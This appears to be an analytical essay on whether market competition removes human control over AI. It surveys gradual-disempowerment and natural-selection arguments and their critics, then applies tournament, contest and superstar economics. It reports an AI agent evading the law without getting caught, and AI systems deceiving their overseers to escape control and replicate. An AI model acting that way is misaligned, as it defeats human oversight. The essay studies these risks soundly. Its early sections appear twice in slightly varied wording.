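# Winner-take-all and niche-sustaining competition in models of AI-driven disempowerment

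## The argument that competition removes human control

AI-driven disempowerment is a hypothetical process in which people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes because AI systems take over the work and decisions that economies, states and cultures depend on. It could happen without any AI system rebelling. In many accounts, competition drives the process, as organisations that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not, until hardly any organisations run by people are left. Competition can be winner-take-all, where a slightly better competitor takes all or nearly all of the reward, or niche-sustaining, where a competitor that is less efficient overall still survives in a particular part of demand or under particular conditions.

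Suppose two firms settle claims for insurance companies using the same AI system, which reads each file and decides whether to pay. At the first firm, employees check each decision before it goes out and overturn the ones they think are wrong. The second firm sends the decisions out without checking them. The first spends $11 on each claim and the second $10, and the insurers can find no difference in quality.

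The first firm is a human-run producer, meaning that people make the consequential decisions, whatever tools they use. The second is an AI-run producer, meaning that AI systems make most of the consequential decisions without effective human review. A reviewer who has eight seconds per file and approves everything does not provide effective review. Delegation means handing an AI system a decision, not only a task. Both firms had the AI read files, but only the second delegated the decision. The cost gap is the human-run producer's unit cost divided by that of its AI-run rival at equal quality, and here it is 1.1.

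With the same cost gap of 1.1, what happens to the first firm depends on the selection intensity, which is how strongly a given difference in performance changes a competitor's chance of surviving or growing. If every insurer moves to the cheaper supplier at once, the firm closes or dismisses its reviewers. If contracts run for years and insurers seldom compare prices, it may survive for a long time on lower profits. It may also have slack, meaning profit or resources beyond what it needs to survive, and spend some of it on reviewers because its owners prefer to.

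### Gradual disempowerment and its four premises

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and more or less willing. Machines that do the work better remove this dependence and weaken people's ability to steer. Decision-makers at every level then come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

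That sentence comes from the summary. Kulveit and colleagues are more guarded in the passage on firms, where they say companies that keep strict human oversight would "likely" suffer a significant disadvantage, "potentially" to the point of becoming uncompetitive. Most of what needs proving is that a significant disadvantage would lead to displacement. The argument can be divided into four premises.

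The argument assumes that human control is costly, and Kulveit and colleagues give several grounds for this premise. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must also meet minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. And firms that expect to automate a job stop training people for it, so the expectation alone can widen the gap between humans and AI. Some of these grounds are open to dispute, since a human reviewer who catches a ruinous error saves the firm more than her salary. Even if the premise is granted, the size of the gap remains open, and it matters because a firm at a 1.02-to-1 disadvantage faces a very different problem from one at a 20-to-1 disadvantage.

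The selection premise is that even a small added cost is enough to eliminate a producer. Its defenders have to show that the costlier producer loses its customers or capital, rather than just earning less, and that this happens soon enough to matter. They don't have to show that it goes bankrupt. The first claims firm, for example, could stay in business by dismissing its reviewers. That would eliminate a human-run producer without showing up in bankruptcy figures.

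The no-shelter premise is that nothing escapes the competition. This is a large claim, since it has to cover licensed professions, public bodies, entire countries and buyers who prefer dealing with people. In support of it, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that gain by replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, and so weaken whatever protection these gave. They add that states face rivals of their own. But they do not hold the premise in its strictest form, since in their discussion of culture they expect that human creators might persist, though increasingly confined to niche markets.

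The argument therefore depends heavily on the influence premise, that people lose influence once human-run producers are gone or marginal, which does not follow from the other three premises. People could own the AI-run firms, buy from them, tax them and vote on the rules they work under. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these powers depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and pay for labour around 60%, and most households can spend because they earn. If wages disappear without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, consumers have less influence, and a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes has less reason to heed them. This disempowerment would be relative if only people's share of influence fell, and absolute if they could no longer secure basic needs.

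### The evolutionary version

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already made a similar argument in Darwinian terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He first presents it as a story that he labels fictional and speculative. Companies begin by checking their AI systems' output carefully. After months or years without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. They then give the systems open-ended instructions, and later control of bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist, he writes, "will simply be outcompeted".

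In the story, firms compete with one another, and the ones that delegate to AI win. AI systems also compete to be adopted and copied by firms. Hendrycks expects "selfish" systems to win this second contest, meaning systems that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they have intentions. His example is an agent that a careless firm has told not to get caught breaking the law. He argues that it will generally do better than an agent forbidden to break the law, because it has more options. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) restated the case for a general audience a few months later.

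To argue that natural selection applies to AI, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy some more than others. Hendrycks also gives web browsers as an example of selection outside biology. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer some protection from competition by making it hard to remove and necessary for certain websites. Users left it anyway, and Microsoft now focuses on Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

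Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and that limits what one can conclude from them. Hendrycks cites the Price equation as their formal basis. In the simplest case, where successors resemble their predecessors exactly, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the factor by which each competitor grows or multiplies in a period, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. If z is 1 for a human-run producer and 0 for an AI-run one, then z̄ is the human-run share of output. If that share starts at one half and the annual growth factor of human-run producers is 1% lower than their rivals', the share drops by a quarter of a percentage point in the first year. If the factor is 50% lower, the share drops by about 17 points. Both markets meet Lewontin's conditions, which establish that a trend exists but not how fast it runs or, unless one already knows who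 is doing the choosing, its direction. Hendrycks also concedes that natural selection depends on competition, which global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent.

### Who does the selecting

The economist Tyler Cowen objected within weeks, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans* (April 2023). He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models, yet Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80% without offering one. Cowen asked for a model in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The model should also let people use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results so that it serves the person who hired it even if its interests differ. In theory, such a contract can get the best possible result from a risk-neutral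 agent. A risk-averse agent would shirk to some degree, but if AI systems shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) argue that Hendrycks expects selfish AI because he conflates two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more copies, including dog breeding, but the expectation of selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild. Boudry and Friederich think domestication is the better comparison. Dog breeders got docile dogs by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. As long as people control which AI systems get copied, they argue, foresighted buyers and developers can weed out disobedient systems in the same way. They add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since some breeders wanted fighting dogs and an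 army might want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources.

This may well be right about docility, but it does not change the competition between firms. A firm would trust the decision to an AI system that pleases its buyers and works honestly under contract. If anything, the second claims firm would have delegated sooner. Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario requires no coordinated power-seeking by AI, so proving that AI systems will stay obedient would not rule it out.

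Boudry and Friederich's discussion of markets bears more directly on the selection premise. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became safer because passengers care about crashes and because regulators and courts punish carelessness. The security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, and some analysts even consider its rules excessive. Producers in both industries paid for costly precautions and survived, which counts against the premise wherever buyers or regulators insist on the precaution. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that human review of AI decisions probably doesn't resemble aviation safety in this respect, because plane crashes are widely known while almost nobody hears about a denied claim that a human reviewer would have paid.

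## The argument that competition removes human control

AI-driven disempowerment is a hypothetical process in which people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes because AI systems take over the work and decisions that economies, states and cultures depend on. It can happen without any machine rebelling. In many accounts, competition drives this process, as organisations that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not, until hardly any human-run organisations are left. In winner-take-all competition, a slightly better competitor takes all or nearly all of the reward. In niche-sustaining competition, a competitor that is less efficient overall can still survive within some part of demand or set of conditions, called a niche.

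Suppose two firms settle claims for insurance companies using the same AI system, which reads each file and decides whether to pay. At one firm, employees check each decision before it goes out and overturn the ones they think are wrong. The other firm sends them out unchecked. The reviewing firm spends $11 to process a claim and its rival spends $10, and the insurers can find no difference in quality.

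The reviewing firm is a human-run producer, meaning that people make the consequential decisions, whatever tools they use. Its rival is an AI-run producer, meaning that AI systems make most of the consequential decisions without effective human review. A reviewer who has eight seconds per file and approves everything is not effective, so having one does not make a firm human-run. The two firms differ in delegation, which means handing an AI system a decision and not only a task. Both have AI read the files, but only the rival also lets it decide. The cost gap, which is the ratio of the human-run producer's unit cost to the AI-run producer's at equal quality, is 1.1.

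With the cost gap fixed at 1.1, the reviewing firm's future depends on selection intensity, which is how strongly a given difference in performance changes a competitor's chance of surviving or growing. If every insurer moves to the cheaper supplier at once, the firm closes or dismisses its reviewers. If contracts run for years and insurers seldom compare prices, it may continue for a long time on lower profits. It may also have slack, meaning profit or resources beyond what it needs to survive, and spend some of it on reviewers because its owners prefer to keep them.

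### Gradual disempowerment and its four premises

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Machines that do the work better remove that dependence and also weaken deliberate steering. Decision-makers at every level then come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

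That sentence comes from the summary. Kulveit and colleagues are more guarded in the passage on firms, where they say that companies that keep strict human oversight would "likely" be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially" to the point of becoming uncompetitive. Most of what needs proving is that a significant disadvantage would lead to displacement. The argument can be divided into four premises.

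The cost premise is that human control is costly. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons for it. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions that have few equivalents for AI. Firms that expect to automate a job also stop training people for it, so the expectation itself can widen the gap. Some of this is debatable, since a reviewer who catches a ruinous error can save a firm more than she costs. But even if the premise is granted, the size of the gap remains open, and a disadvantaged firm faces a very different problem if the gap is 1.02 than if it is 20.

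The selection premise is that a small added cost is enough to eliminate a producer. Its defenders have to show that the higher-cost producer loses its customers or capital, rather than just earning less, and that this happens soon enough to matter. They do not have to show that it goes bankrupt. The reviewing firm could stay in business by dismissing its reviewers, and the loss of a human-run producer would then not appear in bankruptcy figures.

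The no-shelter premise is that nothing escapes the competition, not even licensed professions, public bodies, entire countries or buyers who prefer dealing with people. Kulveit and colleagues support it by arguing that companies that gain by replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, and so weaken whatever protection these gave. They add that states face rivals of their own. But they do not hold the premise in its strictest form, since they allow in their discussion of culture that human creators might persist, though increasingly in niche markets.

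The argument therefore depends heavily on the influence premise, that people lose influence once human-run producers are gone or marginal. This does not follow from the other premises, because people could still own the AI-run firms, buy from them, tax them and vote on the rules they work under. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these powers depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and pay for labour around 60%, and most households can spend because they earn. If people lose their wages, consumers will have less influence unless there is redistribution on an unprecedented scale, and a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes will have less reason to listen to them. The resulting disempowerment would be relative if only people's share of influence fell, and absolute if they could no longer meet their basic needs.

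### The evolutionary version

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had already made a similar argument in Darwinian terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The paper first presents the argument through a story that he labels fictional and speculative. Companies start by checking their AI systems' output carefully, but after months or years without a correction, they drop the checks to save effort. They then give the systems open-ended instructions, and later hand over bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist, he writes, "will simply be outcompeted".

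In this argument, firms compete with one another, and those that delegate to AI win. AI systems also compete to be adopted and copied by firms. Hendrycks expects "selfish" systems to win this second competition, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything. His example is an agent that a careless firm has told not to get caught breaking the law. He argues that it will generally do better than an agent that may never break the law, because it has more options. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) restated the argument later that year in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

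To show that natural selection applies to AI, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since developers build many different systems, they base new ones on old ones, and some get copied more than others. Hendrycks gives web browsers as a non-biological example. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer some protection from competition by making it hard to remove and necessary for certain websites. Users left it anyway, and Microsoft survived by copying its rival. It now puts its effort into Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

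Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and that limits what one can conclude from them. Hendrycks cites the Price equation as their formal basis. In the simplest case, where successors resemble their predecessors exactly, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the factor by which each competitor grows or multiplies in a period, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. If z is 1 for a human-run producer and 0 for an AI-run one, z̄ is the human-run share of output. If this share starts at one half and the growth factor of human-run producers is 1% lower than their rivals', the share drops by a quarter of a percentage point in the first year. If the growth factor is 50% lower, the share drops by about 17 points. Both markets meet Lewontin's conditions, so the conditions establish that there is a trend but not how fast it is. They also don't establish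 its direction until one knows who is doing the choosing. Hendrycks also concedes that natural selection depends on competition, which global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent.

### Who does the selecting

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a model of the argument in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models, yet Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80% without one. He wanted it to include two features. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results so that it serves the person who hired it even if its own interests differ. With a risk-neutral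 agent, such a contract can in theory get the best possible result. A risk-averse agent would shirk to some degree, and if AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop the point about pleasing people at length. They argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more copies, including dog breeding, but the expectation of selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild. They propose domestication as a better comparison. Dog breeders got docile dogs by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. As long as people control which AI systems get copied, foresighted buyers and developers can weed out disobedient ones in the same way. Domesticated systems would not necessarily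 be safe, since some breeders wanted fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources, would be a grave danger.

This argument may well be right that AI systems will be docile, but that doesn't change the competition between firms. A firm would trust an AI system with the decision precisely because the system pleases its buyers and works honestly under contract. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that their scenario requires no coordinated power-seeking by AI, so proving that AI systems will stay obedient would not refute it.

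Boudry and Friederich's discussion of markets bears more directly on the selection premise. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became safer because passengers care about crashes and because regulators and courts punish carelessness. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's security failures, and the settlements that followed helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer, to the point that some analysts consider its rules excessive. Companies in both industries paid for expensive precautions and survived, which counts against the premise wherever buyers or regulators insist on the precaution. Human review of AI decisions may be a harder case, because almost nobody hears when a machine refuses a claim that a human reviewer would have paid, whereas plane crashes are widely reported.

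A recent experiment shows how much the outcome of competition depends on what buyers pay for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. For 25 rounds, every agent did sums with five-digit numbers. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In the accuracy market, agents paid 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, they instead paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with altered copies of profitable agents' prompts. Agents were not told the rules or their results.

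Accuracy began at 37% in both markets. It rose to 94% where errors cost money and fell to 10% where length did, with late prompts in the token market containing lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Nobody had set out to punish accuracy there. A model that writes out its working gets more sums right, so pressure on length dragged accuracy down with it. (In a control condition that removed agents at random, accuracy drifted up to 67%, a change that was not statistically significant, so the rewriting of prompts may account for part of the rise to 94%.)

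Selection was almost equally intense in the two markets at first, but it became stronger in the token market. Under the payment rules, the average agent lost about 215 units in the first round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market. By the last round, the average agent was earning about 70 units in the accuracy market but still losing about 60 in the token market. Bankruptcies averaged 0.74 a round in the accuracy market and 1.99 in the token market, and in eight of the ten token runs the whole final population descended from a single founder.

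The token market leaves out much of a real economy, since the agents never trade and no buyer can leave a supplier that gives wrong answers. But it supports Boudry and Friederich on one point, that the selector's criterion decides which traits win. It also suggests a risk for the foresighted buyers they describe. Insurers who pay for cheap, quick settlements could lose human review without anyone choosing that, much as the token market lost accuracy.

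The virologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry continued the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, a Perspective in the journal PNAS in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution (quoted in The NESS, 2026). They distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people control the process, from open "ecosystem" settings. This distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry lists what the two camps share, including the view that the AI debate focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence.

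Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add a route from the breeder setting to the ecosystem. Boudry had said that they overstate how near the danger is. They answer that even breeders who keep control can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Deception then gives a system leverage over people, which could extend to copying itself with heritable variation. Boudry and Friederich had objected that a system which hides selfish motives from its breeders must already be selfish, so the argument is circular. Müller and colleagues reply that deception lets a system escape its breeders' control whether it evolved or came out of training.

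They also mention a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which applies the cost premise to the AI system itself. Their remedies, in the abstract that The Living Library reprints, include gating replication and reshaping selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become a disadvantage. This assumes that policy can change the selection pressures, which is hard to reconcile with a strict no-shelter premise. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

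### Selection, demand and influence

Writers on all sides of this dispute use "competition" for things that can vary independently. One is how strongly a market selects against firms with higher costs, which can be judged by how quickly those firms shrink, close or copy their rivals. Concentration, the share of a market held by its largest firms, is a poor substitute because it does not measure how hard they compete. A 10% cost disadvantage might hurt a claims firm more in a market of three large firms than in one of three hundred that barely compete.

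Whether demand is differentiated is a separate question. Products are differentiated when they differ in ways that lead some buyers to prefer one even when another is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between products measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. One source of differentiation is demand for human origin, a willingness to pay more because a person made, performed or decided something. If enough insurers will pay $11 for a claim that a person has reviewed, the reviewing firm survives even under very strong selection, because it is the better competitor among those buyers.

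Human influence also doesn't depend only on whether human-run firms survive. If the reviewing firm permanently keeps 2% of the market, its employees decide 2% of claims, but that alone gives no one a say in how machines settle the other 98%. Conversely, every human-run claims firm could disappear while people still decided, as voters, what the law requires insurers to pay.

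## Tournaments, contests and superstar markets

A market can hand everything to one winner without making a small disadvantage fatal. In a lottery, one ticket takes the whole prize, yet someone with 95 tickets against a rival's 100 still wins almost half the time. The selection premise therefore needs more than a single prize. Suppose two producers compete for a reward of size 1, of which the winner gets w₁ and the loser w₂. If the weaker producer wins with probability P, its expected share is

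S = w₂ + P(w₁ − w₂)

Competition is winner-take-all when S is close to zero even for a producer that is only slightly worse. This requires that the loser get almost nothing and that the slightly worse producer almost never win. Economists often use the phrase more loosely, for any contest with a single prize. One example is *success learning and overconfidence in elimination contests* (2026), a model of promotions in which effort and ability affect the odds of winning but don't determine the winner.

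### Paying by rank

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) models a firm that pays two workers according to which of them produces more, whatever the margin. A worker's output is q = μ + ε, where μ is the level of skill the worker invests in and ε is luck. The worker with the higher output gets W₁ and the other gets W₂. Worker j beats worker k with probability G(μⱼ − μₖ), where G is the cumulative distribution of the difference in their luck.

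For a given gap in average output, the weaker side wins more often when luck plays a larger part. Suppose a human-run producer averages 95 units and its AI-run rival 100, with independent, normally distributed luck for each. If the standard deviation is 20 units for both, the human-run producer comes out ahead 43% of the time. That falls to 24% with a standard deviation of 5, and to 4% with a standard deviation of 2.

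The gap between the prizes determines how much less the loser receives than the winner. If the human-run producer wins 43% of the time, its expected share of the reward is 49% when the winner and loser split it 60–40, and 43% when the winner takes everything. If it wins only 4% of the time, its expected share is 41% with the split and 4% without it, so a large second prize can support a producer that nearly always loses.

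In Lazear and Rosen's model of incentives, each worker invests in skill until its marginal cost equals (W₁ − W₂)g(0), where W₁ − W₂ is the spread between the winning and losing prizes and g(0) is how much one more unit of skill raises the chance of beating an equal opponent. More luck lowers g(0), so the firm has to widen the spread to get the same effort. If luck is normally distributed, the efficient spread is about 3.5σV, where σ is the standard deviation of luck and V is the value of a unit of output. Raising both prizes by the same amount affects only whether people enter. The model could explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion without a matching jump in skill. Lazear and Rosen note in a footnote that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor", because workers have no stable levels of investment if luck is too small.

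A firm that runs a tournament chooses the prizes, and it has to offer losers enough to keep them entering. Nobody does this for suppliers in an ordinary market. Lazear and Rosen also show that when everyone knows which worker is better, competition between employers leads them to handicap that worker by about half the skill gap, at least when the gap is small, so the better worker still wins more than half the time. An insurer could similarly give human-run claims firms a price preference to keep them bidding, but it would need a reason to want them.

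### Contests and the exponent r

Another way to describe competition is the contest function associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, in which competitor i wins with probability

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / Σⱼ xⱼʳ

Here x is a competitor's effort or effectiveness, and the exponent r sets how sharply the contest responds to differences in x. At r = 0, everyone has the same chance of winning. Konrad's *Strategy in Contests* (2007) calls the r = 1 case the lottery contest, because each unit of x works like a ticket. As r grows without limit, the competitor with the highest x becomes certain to win. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya find four kinds of derivation for the family of formulas this one belongs to, including one from random noise and one from axioms.

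With two competitors, the odds that one beats the other equal the ratio of its effectiveness to its rival's, raised to the power r. The table gives the chance that a human-run competitor beats a single AI-run rival.

| r | Human-run competitor 95% as effective | Human-run competitor half as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 33% |
| 5 | 44% | 3% |
| 50 | 7% | practically 0% |

Reducing a competitor's chance of winning to 10% takes an r of about 43 if it is 95% as effective as its rival, but just over 3 if it is half as effective. The cost premise and the selection premise can therefore partly substitute for each other. Fairly mild selection can produce displacement if AI is twice as effective, whereas a 5% edge is enough only if the market almost always picks the more effective competitor.

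These figures hold effectiveness fixed. In the full game, competitors also choose how much effort to make. When r is above 2, two equal players have no stable pair of effort levels, so they randomise. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game when r>2* works out this case. The rows for 5 and 50 therefore show how a given difference in effectiveness affects the outcome, but do not predict how hard the firms would try.

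### Repeated rounds

Most firms have to win customers again and again, so even at r = 1 a small disadvantage may matter more than it first appears. The promotion model has four players, who meet in two semifinals and a final. If one of the four is human-run and 95% as effective as each of the others, its chance of winning both rounds at r = 1 is 0.487², or 23.7%. If it has to win ten rounds in a row, its chance is about 1 in 1,330.

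A human-run competitor that is 5% less effective than its rivals is very unlikely to win ten rounds in a row, but even an equally effective one would have a chance of only 1 in 1,024. Nearly all of the danger therefore comes from having to win every round. In a knockout of 1,024 firms, half of them human-run with the same 5% disadvantage, the champion would be human-run about 44% of the time. Ten rounds at r = 1 favor the more effective firms roughly as much as a single round at r = 5.

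The result changes if a defeated AI-run firm returns in the next round as a fresh copy but a defeated human-run firm cannot re-enter. The human-run firm then has a 2.7% chance of surviving five rounds and a 0.08% chance of surviving ten. Even if it were 5% better than its rivals, its chance of surviving ten rounds would be only 0.13%. Human-run firms would disappear from this market because they cannot re-enter, almost regardless of how good they are. The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues had a replacement rule of this general kind.

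Small differences matter more if firms fail only when they fall far enough behind. If two firms compete at r = 1 until one is m wins ahead, a firm's odds of getting there first are its single-round odds raised to the power m, which is exactly Tullock's formula with r = m. The 95% competitor wins 44% of the time if the required lead is 5 and 7% if it is 50. But reaching a lead of 50 takes about 1,670 rounds on average, compared with 25 for a lead of 5, so the speed at which real markets go through rounds matters a great deal.

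### One seller for everyone

Sherwin Rosen described superstar markets in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), published the same year as his tournament paper with Lazear. These markets can arise without any element of chance when a seller can serve everyone at little extra cost and buyers prefer the best.

Suppose a recording by the best pianist is worth $20 to each of a million listeners, and a recording by the second-best is worth $19. Each extra copy costs either pianist $1. The second-best pianist loses money if she charges less than $1, so she can offer a listener at most $18 of value above the price. The best pianist can beat that offer at any price below $2. He sells a million copies at just under $2 and makes a profit of almost $1 million, while she sells none, even though listeners value her recording only 5% less. If both could only play live in a hall with 2,000 seats, he would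 sell out and she would get many of the listeners who couldn't get a ticket to his concert.

The economist Robert Frank extended the idea to many other occupations with Philip Cook in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). Frank says such markets most often come from technologies that extend a performer's reach. He quotes Rosen's observation that each instrument has only a few hundred full-time classical soloists, although the market for classical music has never been larger. Top soloists earn far more than those in the second rank, even though most listeners would struggle to hear the difference.

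In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) rejects Rosen's view that superstars owe their position to greater talent. He argues that people enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can discuss it with others, so a crowd may gather around one of several equally gifted performers. A popular human-run producer could then keep nearly the whole market against a slightly better AI-run one. Rosen's theory supports the selection premise, but in Adler's the producer that takes almost the whole market need not be the better competitor. We could not tell which theory is right from data on market concentration alone.

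### A patent race, a procurement auction and a haircut

The second prize in a patent race is close to zero, since a laboratory that files a week late gets no patent. But a small disadvantage need not make a laboratory much less likely to win. Suppose two laboratories test drug candidates, and every test has the same chance of turning up the best one. Each laboratory's chance of winning is then proportional to the number of tests it runs, which is Tullock's formula at r = 1. A human-run laboratory that runs 95 tests to its rival's 100 wins 49% of such races. If it loses, it may still get something by inventing around the patent.

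Procurement auctions for a standard service come much closer to winner-take-all. Of the two claims firms, the reviewing firm has a cost of $11 per claim and its rival $10. If an insurer gives its whole contract to the lower bidder, and each firm's bid varies around its cost with a standard deviation of $1, the reviewing firm wins 24% of the contracts. With a standard deviation of 25 cents, it wins 0.2%. It would do better if the insurer also scored quality and could see what the reviewers add, or if the rival ran out of capacity.

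Haircutting is not a winner-take-all market. A hairdresser can serve perhaps a dozen people a day, so the best one in a large city gets fully booked and nearly everyone else goes to someone nearby. A slightly worse hairdresser therefore earns only slightly less. But one software system could set appointments and prices for every salon in a country, so a single supplier might take over that part of the trade while thousands of people carried on cutting hair. If the system also decided whom to hire and which salons to close, the salons would no longer be human-run producers, even though people would still cut every customer's hair.

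### What AI-run production changes

Cheap copying matters most in superstar markets, because it removes the limit on how many customers the best supplier can serve. The second-best hairdresser stays in business partly because the best one can only see so many clients. An AI-run claims firm that wins another insurer can rent more computing power, while a rival that has people review claims must hire and train more of them. Serving another customer still costs more than copying a recording, because each claim uses some computing power, and a shortage of chips would bring back a capacity limit.

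In a patent race, copying an AI-run laboratory adds another competitor that could win. If the human-run laboratory faces twenty AI-run rivals, each slightly more effective than itself, its chance of winning at r = 1 falls to 4.5%, compared with 4.8% for an equally effective laboratory. The contest is no more sensitive to small differences in effectiveness than before, but the human-run laboratory loses almost every time because it has so many rivals.

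Copying does not directly affect the spread between first and second prize, which depends on patent law, contract terms and buyers' habits, but it may reduce the role of luck. Lazear and Rosen point out that an error common to both contestants drops out when someone ranks them. If both claims firms use the same AI system, its mistakes affect both, and the visible differences that remain are in what their reviewers cost and what they catch. Insurers that used software to compare suppliers would presumably also notice small price differences more often. Both changes work like a higher r.

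When firms can sell worldwide, many local competitions become one. A hundred towns that each had their own best claims firm now have one winner among them. This only applies to services that can be provided remotely, and licensing rules can prevent some of those from being sold across borders.

Easy copying can also make a single winner less likely. If anyone can rent the same AI system, no AI-run firm has a lasting lead in quality, and the superstar may be the company that supplies the system. The firm that uses human reviewers can rent the system too, so its disadvantage is the cost of the reviewers, which is much smaller than a person's disadvantage against a machine.

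### Competitors who are far behind

The argument that competition removes human control assumes that competitive pressure never weakens. But a competitor with almost no chance of winning has little reason to try hard, which gives the leader less reason to try hard too. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) tested for this effect in professional golf by comparing other players' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. When Woods played, their scores were about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament, or roughly 0.3% of a typical four-round total of 280.

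Brown found no sign that media attention or riskier play explained the result. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009) reports that the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, which suggests that his dominance mattered more than his presence. Brown estimated in the press release *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) that Woods would have earned $48.4 million instead of $54.5 million between 1999 and 2006 if his rivals had played as well as usual.

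Brown's finding that highly ranked golfers play worse against Woods may not hold up. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens repeated the analysis in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (2017) and found that highly ranked golfers who made the cut averaged six strokes worse in tournaments with Woods. That raw difference means little because he may have chosen harder courses. After they allowed for each player's usual score on the course, the weather and the prize money, their estimates were close to Brown's, but they could not rule out that the true effect on highly ranked players was zero. They also cite Connolly and Rendleman, who found that Brown's result no longer held when they added missing tournaments or allowed for conditions that affect a whole field at once. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens found no robust effect in women's golf or alpine skiing either, though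 in women's skiing they found weak evidence that low-ranked competitors did better against a star.

Theory gives a clearer idea of when discouragement should matter. Take a two-player contest at r = 1 for a prize R, in which the players have abilities a and b and pay the same cost per unit of effort. In equilibrium both choose the effort

x = R · ab / (a + b)²

Compared with a contest between equals, effort falls by less than 0.1% if one player is 95% as able as the other, by 11% if one is half as able, and by 67% if one is a tenth as able. Human-run producers that are slightly behind would therefore keep trying. Those that are far behind would cut back, but so would their AI-run rivals, and in this model the cutbacks would not change the human-run producers' chance of winning, which is 9% for those a tenth as able. The leader would have spare resources, which its owners could spend on human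 review or on anything else.

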